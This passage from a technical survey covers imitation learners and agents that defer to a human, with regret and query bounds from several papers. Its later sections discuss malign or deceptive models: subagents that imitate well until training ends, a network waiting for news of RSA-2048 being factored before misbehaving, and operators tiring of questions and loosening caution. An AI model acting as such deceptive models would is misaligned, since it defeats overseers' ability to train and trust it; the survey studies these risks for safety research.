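If α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so doubling the number of equally weighted models multiplies s by about 16. For tasks that restart, Foster and colleagues' bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling that number adds a small constant. Their work also suggests that asking questions doesn't explain the difference, because they prove that in the worst case, interaction with the demonstrator can reduce the data needed by at most a logarithmic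 factor.

If the list is very general, w can be tiny. Suppose the list contains all linear-time programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the shortest program that matches the administrator is 1,000 bits long, which seems far too short for a person, w is around 10⁻³⁰¹ and s is above 10¹²⁰⁰.

Some preliminary training would help, but how much depends on how often the wrong models disagree with the administrator. The administrator could choose every action for the first N steps, and the imitator would start with the resulting weights. If models that confidently predicted the wrong action held half the remaining weight at each step, the true model's weight would double each time and rise from one in 531,441 to nearly 1 in about 19 steps. But the wrong models might instead agree with the administrator almost always, with one making its first mistake at step 1, another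 at step 2 and so on. The true model would then gain very little at each step, and no amount of preliminary training would rule out a wrong model that matched the administrator until the moment that mattered.

Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that if the closest model on the list rarely causes a particular disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they haven't proved this. They also don't know whether a better proof could reduce the dependence on 1/α and 1/w.

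### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea of planning for the worst among the plausible models. Its agent is a reinforcement learner whose models describe the world and its rewards. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those models, and follows the plan for which that value is highest.

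Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their weights. It defers to the mentor if, under those models, the mentor would get more reward than the agent's worst-case value plus some random noise. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

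Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has ever wiped the company's archive. One of the models describes a world that works exactly like the real one until someone wipes the archive, after which every reward is zero forever. No observation can distinguish the two worlds before then, so the ratio of their models' weights stays constant. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the model of the second world in its set, and any plan that wipes the archive has a worst-case value of zero.

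With w now standing for the real world's starting weight, and c for the weight of the other world as a fraction of it, the agent never causes the event for the first time with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

If w is 1/2 and c is 1/1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.9995%. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, as long as it is simple enough for one of the models to detect. But the argument applies to harmless novelties as well as disasters. A very pessimistic agent would also leave it to the mentor to create the first folder of a new kind.

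As β approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do also goes to zero, but this doesn't make the agent an imitator. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so a statistical test can eventually distinguish it from the mentor. Favoring heads is an improvement if the rewards are right. The 2022 imitator has no rewards to pursue, so it applies the same pessimism to the probability of each action. Cohen and colleagues have since proposed using that imitator as a base for training with rewards.

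### Attempts to make it practical

Neither agent is practical in its general form. Cohen and Hutter say theirs is tractable only when the models are very simple, and the 2022 imitator may have to compare up to 1/α models at every step.

Bengio and colleagues reuse the rule for keeping models in a guardrail, a program that blocks another agent's dangerous actions. Each kept model predicts how likely an action is to cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if any of these predictions is above a limit. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest prediction never falls below the true probability of harm.

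Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with 10 choices and 1,024 possible reward patterns, in which a reward above a certain size kills the player. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the player died often. At values in between, the guardrail did roughly as well as one that averaged the models' predictions, and sometimes worse. The values of α small enough for the theorem were of little practical use in this game. They add that approximating the kept set is much harder than approximating the weights.

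In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) replace the long list with a handful of trained models. Their method, *consensus sampling*, draws an output from one model chosen at random and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. In the strictest version, the system accepts the output with a probability equal to the lowest of these probabilities divided by their average. The chance of producing any given output in one attempt is then exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, as in Cohen and colleagues' rule. The system abstains if it has accepted nothing after R attempts.

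The chance of a harmful output is at most R times that of the safest model, and nobody has to define which outputs are harmful. With models A, B and C above, a single attempt would fail 30% of the time, and three attempts would all fail about 3% of the time. But allowing three attempts triples the bound on the risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested a less strict version on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which produced images with a hidden credit card number. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Their method returned none, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. But the source with the hidden number was easy to detect because it gave a probability of zero to every image except its own.

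The main difficulty for language models is that even safe ones may rarely produce the same text. Suppose that 10% of the time, each of two models picks a word that the other never would. They overlap by 90% on a single word but by only about 0.003% on a text of 100 words, so the system would almost always abstain. The method would therefore suit short commands better than long programs. It also cannot learn from the demonstrator's answers, and its guarantee means little unless at least one of the models is safe, which would not be the case if they all shared a blind spot.

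A different approach is to train one network to approximate the weighted average of all the models. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied how much of the theory still holds when this is done for models of the world. The network's average error can be tiny while its error in a world with a small weight is large. With 531,441 equally weighted worlds, an average gap of a thousandth of a bit could come from a gap of 531 bits in just one of them. Suwandi proved that errors proportional to 1/w, where w is the world's weight, are unavoidable in general. They can be even larger if the agent's own actions lead it into situations that were rare in training.

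The same arithmetic is a problem for a pessimistic imitator because its caution often comes from models with very little weight. At the travel agency, a model with one four-millionth of the leading model's weight halved the probability of a recommendation. A network that failed to learn that model would score almost as well in training.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) developed a newer pessimistic agent, which hands control to a mentor based on its own estimates of future reward. According to Suwandi, they proved guarantees about its performance and the events it avoids, but left computable approximations to future work. Suwandi supplies part of what such an approximation would need, including a cautious threshold that never misses a handover the ideal agent would make. But one of Suwandi's counterexamples shows that an approximation can hand over exactly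 when the ideal agent would and still fail to avoid the same events.

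## How much human help does avoiding catastrophe require?

The Bayesian imitator's guarantees depend on the true model's starting weight, which nobody can calculate. Some researchers have looked for guarantees that need no starting weights. Their agents also learn by asking questions, and they prove limits on both the number of questions and the harm the agents do when they act alone.

### Learners that may never be wrong

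Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that must either give the right answer or say "I don't know", after which it finds out the answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed limit, even if an opponent chooses every situation. Because the limit must hold for any sequence of situations, the framework suits an agent whose commands affect what it sees next. *Reliable prediction* considers the same framework for a system that predicts human answers when it can do so reliably and otherwise gathers training data.

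With a finite list of candidate rules, the learner can follow El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of answering only where all the remaining candidates agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one candidate, so with |H| candidates the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another always prevents them. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so an owner who wants to predict fights needs at most 379 questions. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could take over a million questions.

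Ruling out all mistakes can require a great deal of human help. Suppose the administrator deletes a volume only if it passes certain checks from a list of 40, and the agent doesn't know which checks matter. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "keep" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 41 times. A learner that may never be wrong could need to ask on the order of a million questions. But the first learner's mistakes would all be keeping a volume too long, which is harmless. Most of the questions are needed only because the second learner must avoid harmless mistakes as strictly as ruinous ones.

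The agent must also ask more questions when the demonstrator's choices vary. The method of Li and colleagues needs about 18,400 answers to estimate, within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, how often the administrator compresses old log files. They assume realizability and leave learning without it as an open problem.

### Measuring the chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow mistakes but count the risk each one adds. At every step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or queries the demonstrator, whom they call a mentor. Each action's payoff, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of completing the whole run without catastrophe.

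The regret is the demonstrator's chance of getting through T steps safely minus the agent's:

R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, demonstrator's action) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, agent's action),

where μ_t(x, y) is the payoff of action y in situation x. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero for longer runs, while queries become a vanishing share of the steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which permits any number of disasters as long as they become rare. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

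This measure is less informative when the demonstrator is unsafe. If the demonstrator has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting through a long run, an agent that is certain to fail has a regret of 0.001. In their 2025 version, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two chances, so regret is low only if the ratio of the agent's chance to the demonstrator's is close to one.

The agent also needs a way to learn about actions without trying them. Plaut and colleagues assume that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, which they call local generalization. Let π(x) be the demonstrator's action in situation x. For some number L and any two situations x and x′,

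|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If L is 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, copying the demonstrator's action from one to the other adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

### When a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that safety can require constant supervision even with this assumption. If queries are a vanishing share of the steps, the worst-case regret tends to 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the demonstrator would be perfectly safe.

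In their construction, situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two possible actions. The line has f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action carries no risk, while the wrong one is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f). Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating the similarity assumption. A query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is right in any other.

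Suppose L is 1 and an agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps on a line with 100,000 sections. It can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of one in 400,000. The overall chance of catastrophe is roughly 68%. If the agent instead asks a million questions in a billion steps, on a line with about 32 million sections, it asks on 0.1% of steps rather than 1%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 98%.

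The number of sections must be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The catastrophe here comes from hundreds of thousands of small risks rather than one terrible command. It also requires a demonstrator whose choices switch back and forth along the line without any pattern. A real administrator's behaviour has more structure, which an agent can use to ask for help less often.

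### Asking only about unfamiliar cases

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed rule from a known class with a finite VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility used in PQ learning. They also assume that situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. (If an opponent can choose every situation, they need a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension.) At each step, their algorithm does the following:

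1. It picks a policy at random from a list of candidates, favouring those with higher weights.
2. With a fixed probability, it queries the demonstrator regardless of the situation, and lowers the weights of the candidates that were wrong.
3. It looks for a similar stored case in which the demonstrator took the action that the chosen policy proposes. If there is none within a set distance r, it queries the demonstrator and stores the answer.
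4. If it has no reason to query, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. If the agent makes M mistakes, its regret is at most M · L · r. A smaller r lowers the risk from each mistake but makes more situations count as unfamiliar.

Let n be the number of features that describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, over T steps the regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten features, halving the regret takes 2^21, or about two million, times as many steps, and a run of a million steps needs about 720,000 queries. The agent would have to take about 10^42 steps before it had acted alone on 90% of them.

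The random queries in step 2 alone account for the 720,000, and the distance check can add many more. In a run of this length, r is about 0.27. If each of the ten features ranges from 0 to 1, the region within 0.27 of a stored case fills about one 200,000th of the space, so the agent would need hundreds of thousands of stored cases to cover it all. Computation is another obstacle, because the list can contain up to (41/ε)^d candidate policies. Here ε is about two in a million and d is 10, which gives about 10^73.

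The bounds are much better when a single feature, such as a volume's age, is enough to make the decision. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the feature's range into short intervals, asks for help once in each interval it encounters, and splits an interval in half after using it many times. Suppose the administrator deletes volumes past a certain age and keeps the rest, with ages scaled from 0 to 1 and L equal to 1. Over a million steps, the agent can keep its regret below 0.4% with at most 158,000 queries, or 16% of steps. Over a billion steps, it can keep its regret below 0.013% while asking on at most 2.8% of steps.

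### How plausible is the similarity assumption?

Without the similarity assumption, having a simple demonstrator is not enough to make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a demonstrator who takes one action in a single small section of the line and the other action everywhere else. Any departure from the demonstrator's choice is immediately fatal. With 100,000 sections and 10,000 questions, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never asking about the special section. If it never asks, it is almost certain to make a fatal mistake over a million steps, because it will encounter that section about ten times.

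The theorem assumes that no action is always safe, so the agent can't fall back on one whenever it is unsure. In a server room, keeping a storage volume too long usually does little harm, but a company can't always count on having a safe option like that.

The assumption is reasonable for many physical tasks, since a car that steers correctly at one point on a road can usually steer almost the same way a centimetre further on. It is much less reasonable for typed commands, because two screens that differ by one character in a volume's name might require opposite commands. If the distance between those screens is 0.001 and the wrong deletion would certainly ruin the company, L has to be at least 1,000, which makes the regret bound at least 1,000 times as large as it would be with L = 1.

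In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption by pointing out that the features can be anything. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a better choice of features would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the features themselves, as long as it can find out the distance to the nearest relevant stored case.

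That requirement is still very demanding. Plaut and colleagues compare it to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem. For the administrator's agent, such a detector would have to treat a dangerous access token as very different from a harmless one. Its builder would already need to know much of what the agent was supposed to learn from the administrator.

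### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore extends the theory to agents that should also earn reward in a world that never resets. (An early version was titled *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025).) An agent in such a world can't succeed by trial and error, because if one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, it can't find out which is which before it is too late.

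The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. Start with a learner that sees the right answer after every step, and show it the answer on only a random share of steps. If the share is 10%, the limit on its expected mistakes becomes ten times as large. A learner that would have made at most 20 mistakes now makes at most 200 on average.
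2. Add the rule of asking whenever no similar stored case supports the proposed action. If L is 1 and "similar" means within a distance of 0.001, each of the 200 mistakes adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of 0.2.
3. Apply the same agent to a task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Its expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most T + 1 times the regret from the second reduction, or about 20% of the largest possible reward.

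The third reduction works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. Some of these functions describe the chance of ending up in a particular set of situations. The guarantee therefore limits how much the situations the agent reaches can differ from those the demonstrator would have reached, which in turn limits the difference between the agent's reward and the demonstrator's.

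In this example, the second reduction is more demanding, because covering the space to within a distance of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 stored cases in one dimension but 10^30 in ten dimensions.

The later paper also has different rates for avoiding catastrophe. The table compares the two papers, again ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the space.

| Number of dimensions | Times as many steps to halve the regret, *Avoiding Catastrophe* | The same, *Safe Learning* | Queries in a million steps, *Avoiding Catastrophe* | The same, *Safe Learning* |
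|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 534,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 720,000 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent now asks roughly a quarter fewer questions, but its regret falls slightly more slowly. A command-line screen would probably need far more than ten features. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recordings could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space with its own questions. An imitator normally has such recordings, so these rates may be too pessimistic for familiar work. But the agent would still have to ask about situations the recordings don't cover.

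Asking for help also requires a mentor who is available to answer. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study agents that have no mentor and have to protect themselves by abstaining.

### An advisor who never takes a fatal action

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that far fewer questions can be enough under stronger assumptions. The agent knows which situations are rewarding but not how its actions lead to them. Some actions lead into traps, where the agent permanently loses some of its long-run reward. It can delegate any step to an advisor, who never takes an action that leads into a trap and chooses a best action with at least some small probability.

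Kosoy keeps the Bayesian approach, with N hypotheses that start with equal weight. Each one describes both the world and the advisor. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best plan under it for a while. It takes an action only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of choosing that action, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. If the true hypothesis is still among those remaining, any action that passes this test is safe because the advisor might take it. The agent also discards hypotheses whose weight falls too low, which carries a small risk of losing the true one.

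With a planning horizon of a million steps, the number of delegations is about 32 if we ignore constants, compared with 534,000 queries for Plaut and colleagues' agent in ten dimensions. The delegating agent can also outperform its advisor. An advisor who chooses the best command only one time in ten is good enough, as long as the other nine choices are safe.

The constants matter, though. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who is right one time in ten. Even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound on lost reward is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 46 million steps. It falls to 1% of the maximum only at a horizon of about 5 quadrillion steps.

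The theorem also requires that the number of situations be finite and that the initial list of hypotheses include a true one. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. Finally, the advisor must have exactly zero probability of taking a fatal action. The Bayesian imitator's best guarantee has the same requirement, and it is just as hard for a person to meet here.

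### When the demonstrator's choice is close

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstrators who sometimes give wrong answers. In selective sampling, a learner sees situations one at a time and decides which ones to ask about. The agent tries to match the demonstrator's most likely choice in each situation, without copying occasional mistakes.

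The number of questions depends on the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the demonstrator's most likely and second most likely actions. The agent considers all the models that fit the answers so far, and asks if they differ enough that another action might be the most likely one. With constants and logarithms left out, the number of queries over T separate decisions is at most

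T_ε + R · E / ε²,

where T_ε is the number of situations with a margin of at most ε, R is the total error of the method that estimates the probabilities, and E is the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension measures how many situations in a row can each still surprise a learner that knows the answers to the earlier ones. For a simple linear model with ten parameters, R and E are each about 10. If ε is 20 percentage points, the agent needs about 2,500 questions plus one for every close choice. If 1% of a million choices are close, that makes about 12,500, or 1.25% of steps.

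The amount of human help needed must depend to some extent on the complexity of the model. Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem with 1,000 candidate models and a million decisions, in which any method that asks fewer than 1,000 questions can make at least 1,000 more errors than the demonstrator's most likely choices would.

For tasks with many steps, the bound includes close choices only in situations that a demonstrator without slips would reach. This is sensible because a good driver may be sure what to do on a normal road but not in the emergencies that a learner causes. The bound grows with roughly the square of the task's length. In a pole-balancing test, the agent did as well as one that asked at every step, while asking far fewer questions.

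They also prove that, in the worst case, learning from recordings alone what a demonstrator would do without slips requires twice as many recorded runs for each extra step in the task. Foster and colleagues found that asking questions could reduce the data needed only slightly, but their imitator only has to match the demonstrator's actual performance, including the slips.

The margin assumption is plausible for much of an administrator's work, where one command is clearly right. Old log files are the exception. Their margin is zero, so the agent could ask about them every night without exceeding the bound.

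The bigger problem for a safeguard is that the margin measures how close a choice is, not how much damage a mistake would do. In the linear example, the theorem still allows about 50 extra mistakes in cases with a clear right answer. For longer tasks, the theorem also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but a company that loses its archive in one attempt won't have it back for the next.

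## What if a wrong model of the human looks right until it matters?

Suppose one of an imitator's candidate models matches the administrator on every command for five years, then one night outputs a command to delete the company's archive. If the true model is still among the candidates, the two disagree that night and the imitator asks the administrator what to do. This protection requires one question for each such moment, so the total number of questions depends on how many models like this there are.

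A model could fail this way by accident, for example because it is wrong only about a type of backup that nobody has used yet. Researchers worry more about malign hypotheses, also called treacherous or deceptive models. These contain something like an agent with its own goals, which predicts well to keep its influence and predicts wrongly when that would serve its goals.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that very general lists of models will contain such candidates. The Solomonoff prior gives every computer program a starting weight, with longer programs getting less. Some short programs simulate whole universes, where intelligent beings might evolve. Those beings would have reason to alter their world's output if they thought someone elsewhere was using it to make predictions.

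### A question for every decision

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented the imitator that acts on the lowest probability as a way to limit what malign models could achieve. (Inner alignment means ensuring that a trained model doesn't pursue goals other than the one it was trained for.) Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with a case in which that protection requires a great deal of resources.

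Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models, one of them right, and 1,000 decisions that could each be ruinous. On 999 of the decisions, every model predicts the right command except one wrong model, a different one each time. On the remaining decision, all 999 wrong models predict a ruinous command and only the true model doesn't. The imitator always sees one model disagree with the rest, and it doesn't know which decision is the exception, so it can't safely side with the majority. It has to ask the human every time until only one model is left, which can take 999 questions.

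In cases like this, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the starting weight of the true model. Christiano thought p was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human, which is the weight of a program about 100 trillion bits long. Learning theorists usually aim for a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Cohen agreed that no method could avoid the problem in Christiano's example, and that the proven bound for the imitator was even worse.

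But Cohen also thought the example was far from realistic. Most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things, and Cohen guessed that at least half of those that outweigh the true model would fail to predict even the first paragraph of text the agent saw. Ordinary evidence would therefore remove them quickly. The models left at the end would be the ones able to predict correctly, so the result would depend on how much weight the malign models have compared with the true one. Christiano accepted that progress would be fast for a while, but wanted a theorem about the stage after that, which must come if there are any malign models.

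### Kosoy's count

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs far fewer questions when malign models have little weight. Let ε be an upper limit on their total starting weight and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true model. The agent discards every model with a weight below δ. For simplicity, each decision has two options and each model makes a definite prediction. The agent then adds up the weight behind each option:

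- If one option leads by more than ε, or has no opposition, the agent takes it.
- Otherwise, it queries the demonstrator and discards every model that was wrong.

Suppose ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%. If models with 60% of the weight predict keeping a volume and models with 40% predict deleting it, the agent keeps it. Even if every malign model predicted keeping it, the others would still favour keeping it. If the split is 50.3% to 49.7%, malign models could have decided the result, so the agent asks.

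The number of queries is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so at first each answer removes about half the remaining weight. After about seven queries, little more than 1% is left. From then on, each query removes at least one model, and only about ten models of weight 0.1% fit into 1%. That makes about 17 queries in total, and an exact count gives at most 19. An agent that asked whenever any two models disagreed might need 999 queries, because up to 1,000 models can each have a weight of 0.1%. In Christiano's example, malign models have almost all the weight, so ε is close to 1 and the formula again gives about 1,000.

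The saving comes from acting even when the true model is outvoted, so Kosoy has to assume that any prediction based only on non-malign models is safe. That assumption can fail if those models share a blind spot. For example, if most of them don't account for a dangerous access token, they may outvote the true model, and the agent may delete a live volume. The 2022 imitator wouldn't do this while the true model is in the kept set, because it never takes an action that model rules out. Kosoy also acknowledged that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless model.

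Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles how many queries are needed for demonstrators who never vary, but expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² for those who do, because a malign model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. In the example, that term would rise from 10 to 100.

### How much weight could malign models have?

These numbers are small only because the example sets ε/δ at 10. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is at least 2^100 (about 10^30). If each extra bit of length halves a model's weight, the ratio reaches 2^100 when the honest model is 100 bits longer than a malign one. For models a trillion bits long, that is a difference of one part in 10 billion. Christiano would be surprised if their lengths were much closer than that.

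Cohen pointed out that one query is enough to expose a single malign model, however much weight it has. The number of queries needed grows only when many malign models each outweigh the true one. Christiano answered that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there must be about 2^100 malign programs that are also shorter, because adding arbitrary bits to the short program would produce them.

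Cohen expected many of these models to err at the same moments, because some moments offer far more influence than others. If 90% of the remaining malign models erred at the same moment each time, three queries would reduce 1,000 of them to one. Spreading out their errors would take more of the demonstrator's time, but no individual model gains from changing when it errs to help the others.

Christiano thought that competent malign models would spread out anyway, because a quieter moment is a better choice if a crowded one makes a query almost certain. He argued that with a billion such models and a budget of a billion queries, the harm would be at least as great as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

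Cohen replied that the imitator decides whether to ask after seeing the models' predictions, so as long as it keeps the true model, it has a chance to ask whenever a malign model departs from the true one. Malign models could then succeed only if the operators eventually tired of the questions and raised α, the setting that determines how many models the imitator keeps. I think that is a serious risk. A company whose agent had asked a billion questions without preventing any visible harm would face a lot of pressure to make it less cautious.

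Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked whether malign models could all predict perfectly until the true model had dropped out, and then err together. Cohen answered that this wouldn't happen if α was low enough, because models that match the true model exactly gain no weight relative to it.

### Is the honest model simpler?

Cohen's other reason for optimism was that a malign model has to compute both what the human would do and when to depart from it. The first computation alone would give an honest model, which should therefore need fewer bits than the malign one. On this view, the ratio could be small.

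Christiano objected that part of a program can take more bits to write out than the whole program. For example, a compressed file is shorter than the document the computer produces when opening it. Similarly, a short program might describe an agent that works out a detailed model of the administrator, and writing that model down directly would take more bits than the program. Cohen's argument works only if the reasoning that produced the model can be separated from the agent's goals, and Christiano thought separating them was the difficult part.

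If Cohen is right, abstention is also less necessary, because an agent could use the simplest model that fits the recordings. Cohen accepted this and described the work on malign models as a precaution in case that view was wrong.

Kosoy proposed changing the starting weights so that malign models would lose some of their advantage. Christiano was wary because an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw in the weights.

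### Training that finds only one model

All of this assumes the agent compares many models. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts one set of parameters in small steps and produces one network. Christiano expected efficient learners in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. Running all the necessary models would multiply the computation by about ε/δ, which is tolerable if the ratio is 10 but impossible if it is 2^100.

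Hubinger thought most of the danger came from this difference. If gradient descent finds a deceptive network more easily than an honest one, it doesn't help that an honest network is among the possibilities. Realizability guarantees only that the true model is one of those possibilities, and a training process that searches a tiny part of them may never reach it.

Kosoy suggested training an ensemble and checking how well its members agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that there was evidence that they become more alike as they grow. Vlad Mikulik raised the same problem but would still trust an ensemble more than a single network. Cohen agreed that an ensemble's errors may be correlated and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. The members of an ensemble can therefore share a malign strategy, just as they can share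 a blind spot.

Kosoy also proposed training a network on a large number of artificial worlds, with a reward for correct predictions, a penalty for wrong ones and neither for asking. A network that performed well in n such worlds without a serious error would have a failure rate on the order of 1/n. This estimate applies to the real world only if the network can't distinguish the artificial worlds from the real one.

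Hubinger doubted that this was possible for any system capable enough to compete. Text from the internet shows what year it is, for example. A deceptive network could also wait to misbehave until it saw news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Its trainers couldn't test for this by showing it the factors, because they don't know them. Kosoy answered that the network would see no real-world data during training and that the real world would, by assumption, resemble a random draw from the artificial ones. Hubinger questioned whether that assumption could hold in practice.

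Little of the disagreement is now about mathematics. Christiano accepted Kosoy's count, and Hubinger accepted that Cohen's result was progress for a Bayesian learner. Some mathematical questions remain, such as how many queries a varying demonstrator requires. The relative length of honest and malign models is also a mathematical fact for a fixed list of programs, though nobody knows how to calculate it. But theorems about Bayesian learners can't establish whether gradient descent produces deceptive imitators in real training, or whether separately trained imitators would deceive in the same way.

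### Is imitation safe without any abstention?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, whether or not they ask for help. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which training discourages. They conclude that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to justify every step with great care.

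They then try to rebut six arguments for that outcome, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. One comes from an essay that Christiano wrote in 2016 and resembles the argument about the Solomonoff prior. A predictor might seriously consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data it sees, and that they will insert well-timed mistakes. (Christiano considers this possible, not likely, for the AI systems people will actually build.)

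Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate, perhaps at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. They argue that a hypothesis that picks directly from those worlds, without any beings, would be simpler. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own world too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a similar intuition, that any predictor reasoning properly would take such beings only as seriously as we should, and explains why its author has partly abandoned it.

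The argument that matters most for neural networks comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A network might contain a subagent, a part that plans towards its own goal. If the subagent understood that training changes the network whenever the network imitates badly, it would imitate well until training ended and then pursue that goal.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. An imitator's training gives a subagent no evidence that its choices affect the outside world, or that it will still exist after the next adjustment to the network. The subagent only has to help predict the current action, and one with no beliefs about its future would do that just as well. Their argument seems right for an imitator that learns only from recordings of a human, but less convincing for an agent that keeps learning on the job, because its later data show what happened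 after its own commands.

The other reason is that a deceptive subagent does nothing useful during training. Some other part of the network must already work out what the human would do, and the subagent only approves the result, which Cohen and Hutter say takes no ability. Gradient descent should therefore gradually repurpose the subagent's parameters. The subagent cannot control how training changes them, because approval is its only viable choice.

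Cohen and Hutter say that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the design of the network. If the subagent and the imitating part share parameters, the pressure to remove the subagent is harder to predict. That pressure could also be weak, because a subagent that always approves doesn't make the network's predictions worse. They report no experiments that measure it. They also object that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, and so don't show that imitators would behave this way.

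### What would a human do with that much power?

Some critics accept that the imitator would be accurate but question whether the humans it imitates would be safe. Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper in a forum post of the same title. In response, Matthew Barnett agreed with the paper's conclusion but thought its main argument was weak. Barnett argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we know little about whether anyone would want to. We have "zero data", Barnett said, on what a person would do with that much power. Barnett thought imitators are probably safe because they won't become very powerful, but that relying on an AI system's weakness is a poor long-term strategy.

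Grilo replied that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Grilo argued that few people would risk a comfortable fortune to gain control of a tenth of the world's wealth, and that very few would want human extinction. Barnett thought many people would take that much wealth without others' consent if they could.

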